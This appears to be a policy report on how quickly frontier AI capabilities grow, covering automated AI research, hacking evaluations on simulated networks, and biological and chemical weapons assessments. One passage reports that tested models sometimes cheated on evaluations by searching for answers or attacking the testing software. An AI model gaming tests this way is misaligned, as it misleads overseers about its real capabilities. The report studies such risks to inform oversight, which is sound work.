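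Tadepalli replaces the single parameter r with two conditions, both of which must hold for progress to accelerate. AI has to become capable of new research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks people still have to do will hold up the work. The cost of running AI on tasks it can already do also has to fall quickly enough, because otherwise the company has to spread the same computing power across more and more tasks.

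He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. Using METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete, he estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). His estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

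Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast. The analysis is mainly useful for showing that the speed of efficiency gains matters most. The share of explosions rose from 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of those gains differ by a factor of about ten, but companies could narrow that range with data they already hold.

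AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model consists of two procedures that each use half of the computing power. If AI reduced the computing power needed for one of them to zero, the total would fall by half, and further savings would have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that ends when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

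### Long training runs

A developer has to finish one round of improvement before the next can build on it, and training a frontier model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He proves that, however much each round achieves, progress cannot become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. He thinks it will probably stop shrinking well before it gets near zero. He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate from human speed to a much faster but steady machine speed, then level off as AI approaches some limit.

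Developers may be able to shorten the rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. Developers can also keep improving the same model after its initial training. It's unclear how much time either approach can save.

A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee much warning, because each generation could bring a larger improvement. If every generation took three months and made models eight times better at some task, the doubling time would be one month. In the hypothetical case, a single new model could take the capability from the first sign to the dangerous level. Ord worries about such jumps because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

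He adds that progress can be dangerous without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How much of the research does AI do now?

AI companies supply most of the figures on how far they have automated their own research. Papers by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also surveyed technical workers.

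| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that went to running AI for internal coding | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
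| Anthropic researchers' view of how much Claude Mythos Preview raised their productivity | About 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its staff |
| Technical workers' view of how much AI raised theirs | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |

All of these point to rapid change, but none measures how much faster AI is improving. A company whose AI writes 80% of its code does not necessarily move five times as fast, because writing code may never have been the slowest part of the work. Similarly, the 26% is the share of AI R&D work that Anthropic says its model "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but people still supervise the model.

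People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. The survey figures are workers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain at Anthropic is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI made software engineers less productive, though today's models are far more capable than those in the study.

Tests of particular research skills have produced mixed results. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshop reviewers can be somewhat less strict than those for the main conference. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to try next. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025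 models. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

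- **The return to research** is how fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort. The authors set it at 1, on the basis that both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of software on capability** is about 6.5 index points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- **The effect of capability on research** is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. Nobody has measured this directly.

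The product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, the authors assume that AI gave engineers little help in early 2025 and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey at face value. Spread over 16 index points, that is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below the 15% threshold, so the loop would not sustain itself, even though the survey figure is probably too high. However, the 9% is an average, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising.

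The threshold is less certain than the 9% figure suggests. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests, the threshold rises again. Based on this calculation, a strong self-sustaining loop was unlikely to be already under way, but how far away one is remains very uncertain.

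AI can speed up progress long before the feedback loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. Companies are still adding researchers and chips, and AI makes both more productive.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

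METR estimated from Anthropic's own index of benchmark results that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's wider range is 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

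In informal Slack polls, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which is far more than the measured speed-up. Part of this gap may reflect the bottlenecks described above, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment.

METR could have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw signs that AI's fully independent contributions could soon matter more.

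Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

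METR's range includes the 2.4-fold speed-up that would use up the government's margin in the hypothetical case. The comparison is rough, because METR measured general ability at one company and the hypothetical case uses AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks. AISI estimated that doubling time in February 2026, so it may already include some of the same acceleration. Still, governments should not treat faster progress from automated research as purely a future problem.

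### Forecasts

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of forecasts about effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, was 8%. METR's finding at Anthropic makes these figures look low, although it concerns a different measure and only one company.

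In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. His forecast doesn't cover how fast progress would then be, which would still depend on r and on the bottlenecks. Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he works for a company with a commercial interest in the idea.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements of time horizons, which at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months. They call such extrapolations tentative. Tadepalli puts METR's doubling times at four to seven months.

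The difference between these rates matters for any plan that depends on a date. Going from 16-hour tasks to 500-hour tasks, which take a person about three months, requires five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate and almost three years at the slowest. METR's current tasks go up to only about 16 hours, so its tests can't yet show which rate AI is following.

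## How fast have cyber capabilities grown?

Governments have better evidence on the growth of AI hacking skills than on most other dangerous capabilities, partly because success is easy to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

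Scores like these show that models have improved a great deal, but they don't give a doubling time, which a government needs to work out how much warning it has.

### How AISI measures the pace

AISI's time horizon for hacking comes from what it calls a narrow suite of tasks. Each is a self-contained exercise in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Experts completed more than a third of the tasks while being timed, and AISI relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the tasks, using up to 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

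For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of an expert's time. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the suite. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

AISI estimates doubling times by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date. This method gave a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of that period came before November 2025, so at least part of the change probably reflects a better estimate of how fast models were already improving. The change doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter.

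Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May 2026, AISI said it was too early to tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving out any one of those before Mythos gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software engineering tests, using the same 80% success rate and starting in late 2024, and got 4.2 months. The agreement is reassuring, but cyber and software engineering skills overlap so much that one would expect them to improve together.

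The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. The suite therefore can't be used to find how long a task has to be before these models start to fail, and AISI would need harder tasks to measure how fast their successors are improving.

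### A bigger budget makes the trend steeper

The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is low. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising it to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks in the suite needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

Models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, with an hour-long task requiring millions and a week-long one billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a high limit than older ones, so the limit affects the estimated speed of progress as well as the estimated level of capability. For models released in the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

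If that difference applied to the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months instead of 4.7. In the hypothetical case, where the danger arrives three doublings after the first sign and the government needs six months to respond, the government would have 2.8 months to spare instead of 8.1. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 60% and the 4.7 months come from different sets of models.

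The larger budget is probably the better guide to what a serious attacker could do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists the model's price as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, 50 million tokens would cost between $1,250 and $6,250. A criminal group with access to the model could easily afford that, and the price of a given level of performance tends to fall.

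### The Last Ones

Real attacks involve many steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI built simulated networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

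Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on systems that control industrial equipment. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
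|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The three successes on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

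According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave its partners the newer version on April 7, and the weaker one was an early internal version. AISI's first published results therefore understated the capabilities those partners already had. Anyone relying on those results would not have learned until May that the model could complete both ranges.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so even the higher success rates may understate how often an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would succeed.

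### What a simulated network leaves out

The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first. Nobody is watching for attacks, much of the usual security software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

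*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on a set of more realistic ranges. The systems completed a meaningful share of the attacks, including some that required gaining a foothold and then moving further into the network. But their results varied from run to run, and they often failed in the later stages of an attack. They also triggered honeypots, which are decoys set up to catch intruders, and left other warning signs, so a human security team might well have stopped them.

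These failings make a successful attack on a major bank less likely than the range results suggest. They protect an organisation less if it has no security team and installs updates late. A government that waited until models could beat strong defences would miss the earlier point at which models became a danger to organisations with weaker ones.

Test results can also be too high if a model cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and AISI knows of no published score that cheating has inflated. However, this checking adds to the detection lag, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to spot as models improve.

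### Was Mythos ahead of the trend?

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. They call this ability a "step-change" over earlier models.

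Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI, thought the alarm was misplaced. According to Clawdbytes (2026), he argued that Mythos was in line with earlier models on the general Epoch Capabilities Index. He also objected that METR, in its best-known figure, counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds only half the time. He attributed much of the improvement to conventional software tools used with the model, and he expected exponential growth to level off.

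Marcus may be right about general ability, but a model that is average for its date overall can still be far ahead in hacking. Epoch AI built a separate index from about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This agrees with AISI's finding that both models beat its earlier trends, but the two results are not independent because Epoch AI's index includes some of AISI's tests.

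His objection to the 50% success rate doesn't apply to AISI's horizon either, since AISI uses an 80% rate. AISI also used only simple software around the models, which limits how much of the gain could have come from elaborate tools. If tools did account for much of it, a real attacker could use them too.

In the hypothetical case, a jump equal to 7 months of progress soon after the first sign would cut the government's warning from 14.1 months to 7.1, leaving a margin of about one month. Across Epoch AI's interval, the margin would range from about 5 months to minus 5. The government wouldn't get the lost months back even if growth later returned to the old trend.

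The evidence is weaker for finding new flaws than for exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already searched curl with several AI tools.

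Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may be that it produces fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could still help attackers and defenders a great deal, because people have to check what the models find.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's capability thresholds give two dates for cyber progress, though the company doesn't publish a doubling time for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do so by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

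A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the step as a precaution. On August 7, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On September 1, just under seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

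If a government had received its first warning on the first date and needed six months to respond, its measures would have taken effect less than a month before OpenAI announced that capabilities had reached the dangerous level. A law that needed two years to take effect would have been less than a third of the way through that period by the time of the announcement.

The interval is a rough measure, because both dates record when a company made a decision. GPT-5.3-Codex may not have been able to do what the High level describes. If so, the first model that could came later, and the true interval was shorter. Astra must also have existed before September 1, which would shorten the interval further. But an earlier model might have reached High without OpenAI noticing, which would make the true interval longer.

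At a doubling time of 4.7 months, seven months is about one and a half doublings. If OpenAI's models followed AISI's trend, the gap between the two levels would be half the gap between the first sign and the dangerous level in the hypothetical case.

### Did automated research cause the gains?

If these gains came from more computing power and ordinary improvements in training, they should continue at about the same pace for as long as companies can keep adding computing power. If AI did much of the research behind them, they could accelerate as the models improve.

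*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at security tasks. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking model, and calls these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026). That explanation doesn't settle the underlying cause, since AI could have done some of the research behind those improvements.

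The timing suggests that automated research didn't start the faster trend. AISI's 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when people were still doing nearly all of the research. In January 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code.

For Mythos Preview itself, the most detailed account comes from the company. In the model's system card, a document that describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic compares the recent pace of its models' general progress with the earlier pace, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company divided the two periods. There were few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score is very uncertain. Even so, Anthropic had to consider whether AI had doubled its rate of progress, which would have crossed one of its capability thresholds. It gives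 four reasons for thinking not:

- The researchers behind the gains that the company could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The speed-up happened while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier and weaker models.
- Anthropic estimates that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger.
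- Staff initially credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When the company followed these up, they turned out to be smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out an idea that a person had specified.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic considers the research details too sensitive to publish. It did give external reviewers more detail. The second reason shows only that Mythos Preview was not responsible for its own creation, not how much the earlier models helped. The third depends on an estimate of how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, which the economic studies of the feedback loop could not determine precisely. The company also has an interest in the answer, because it would face stricter requirements if the model had crossed the threshold.

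In July, Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

METR's later assessment makes it harder to dismiss automated research as a cause of faster progress. If AI accounted for about 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below Anthropic's threshold of two, but it implies a much larger role for AI than the company's interviews suggested. Both findings could be right if most of AI's contribution came after April, because METR's period extends about six months past the announcement of Mythos Preview. Neither finding is specifically about hacking.

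Ordinary training is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the growth in hacking skills up to early 2026, though AI has probably contributed more since then. To test this, a developer could compare models that it trained with equal computing power and tested with equal budgets. If the newer models were better at hacking, the gain would have come from better methods or data rather than higher spending. The developer would also need records of which changes produced the gain, whether people or AI proposed them, and how long the work took. It could also randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its latest model, and measure how much each team's work improved the next model.

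GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's trend. This could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic had both automated more of their research, or that both had bought more chips and adopted similar training methods. Governments would need internal data from both companies to distinguish between these explanations.

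## How fast have biological and chemical weapons capabilities grown?

AISI can estimate a doubling time for hacking ability because testers soon know whether an attack on a practice network worked. They can't test weapons skills as directly. As Bengio and colleagues note, studying whether AI helps people build biological or chemical weapons could break national security laws or the treaties that ban those weapons, so researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks. The public evidence consists mostly of written tests and companies' decisions about their own models. It shows that models have become far more knowledgeable, but it isn't enough to estimate a doubling time.

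### Precautions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model of its own. According to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model did better than its predecessors in internal tests at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests, which included virology questions, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people with the early stages of acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues say that in one such trial, AI helped substantially more with stand-in tasks than the internet alone did. Earlier studies had found little or no effect.

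Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the dangerous level. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. It called this a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind also added safeguards in 2025, after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

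When a company decides it can no longer rule out a danger, the model may be dangerous or the tests may be too weak to tell. A government can still treat the decision as an early warning, because the company acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm. But the date of the decision is a poor measure of how fast capabilities have grown, since a more cautious company would make the same decision sooner.

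### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can take the place of the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team could then do the whole job without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

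| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as past CB-1. Below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as past CB-1. Below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as past CB-1. Below CB-2 |

The April entry comes from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

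The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed assessment calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the threshold. The discussion of the test results concludes only that this one "may" do so. An official who read just the summary would see a stronger finding than the evidence supports.

Anthropic has also treated weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, as past CB-1. Yet in June 2026 it judged that Sonnet 4.6's successor, Sonnet 5, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain. It has since given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the CB-1 label. Once every new model gets the same label, the label can't show how much more capable each one is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 adds that the company may say less about whether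 a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. That is reasonable for a company deciding on safeguards, but it gives governments less information about how fast capabilities are growing.

CB-2 is therefore the threshold to watch. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was too weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. But the company thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts developing a new biological weapon and materially raise their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

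The wording of the threshold changed shortly before that judgment. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the newer one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that materially helps expert teams would be harder to place below the earlier threshold, so outsiders can't assume that the judgments before and after the change used the same standard.

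Anthropic designed Opus 4's safeguards for a danger much like CB-1, and more than 15 months later it still placed its best model below CB-2. If a law takes two years to bring into force, a government that began work on it in May 2025 would have it in force in May 2027. After the June judgment, it would be unwise to count on models staying below CB-2 until then.

### Scores that can't double

These judgments rest partly on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions, many with images. Human experts average 22%. Anthropic updated the test in September 2026 and published scores on both versions.

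| Model | Released | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 58% |

All four models score more than twice as high as the experts. The two versions of the test rank Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in opposite orders, so a difference of a few points means little. Scores show no clear improvement after June, which could reflect a pause in progress or a limit of the test. A score of 59% can't double as AISI's task lengths can, because the maximum is 100%.

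Models also do well on some biological design problems that a computer can score. In one test, they study data on RNA sequences, predict how well other sequences will perform and design better ones. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people a biotechnology company had tested since 2018. Anthropic treats a good result as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can design new biological sequences, a skill that could contribute to many threats. It plans to drop a separate DNA design test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a living system.

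High scores on short tests don't guarantee success on a longer project. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 failed both attempts, producing 17 designs in one of them after giving up on part of the goal. Three attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, but a government that had seen only the automated scores would not have known about this difference.

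In June, Anthropic also gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In its September exercise, with five teams using Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

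These results suggest that AI can largely make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. The evidence is thin because there were only a few teams and all of them used AI. The 72.5 days is an estimate, and nobody tried out the plans. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR also notes that Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 depends heavily on exercises with people. These exercises take more time and effort than automated tests, and Anthropic skipped them for Opus 5 because it did not consider that model its most capable.

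### Less is known about chemistry

Chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical weapons exercises for Opus 5. For Mythos 5, it compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but their plans still had practical problems that the model couldn't solve.

Expert opinion is also inconsistent. Two chemists rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third chemist gave it zero, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The DualChem chemistry scores come from a single date, October 2026, so they can't show a trend, but future rounds of the same test could.

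### A trial with 153 novices

None of these tests measures whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its randomised trial of that question as the largest and longest. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions.

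The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included a version of Opus 4 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic had just placed Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The other 76 participants could use the internet but no AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

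The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
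| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main measure, which could easily be chance. AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap in success rates was in growing cells, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

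Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

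The trial therefore doesn't settle whether AI gives novices meaningful help. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size could matter a great deal if many people tried to make a weapon, because a single success might be catastrophic.

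A real attempt would also be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine their separate, partly simplified tasks into one project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

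### Eight months from first session to publication

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the last session and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it. By the time the results came out, newer models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had replaced those in the trial. The data were more than a year old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

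The results also came too late for the main international survey of the evidence. In that report, which also appeared in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund a novice trial whose results were not yet available. They probably meant this trial, since the Forum was one of its two funders.

If biological capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for hacking, they would more than triple between the trial's first session and its publication. This is only a rough guide, since biology may move at a different pace. In the hypothetical case, a government that waited for such a trial and then needed six months to respond would have about ten days to spare, compared with 8.1 months if it could act at the first sign.

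Researchers could analyse and publish a trial faster, but they can't do much to speed up the laboratory work, because cells take time to grow. The low success rates also suggest that a more conclusive trial would need more participants or more weeks. The tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 avoid this delay by relying on questions, computer tasks and written plans, so they can't replace the trial's evidence about laboratory work.

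### Why laboratory skill may lag behind test scores

OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts on written problems about virology laboratory work, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. In a trial, only 5.2% of the participants who could consult o3 completed the core tasks.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching someone else do it. A person may read correct instructions and still contaminate a sample, or fail to notice that cells look unhealthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users lowered their estimates of how much the models helped them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

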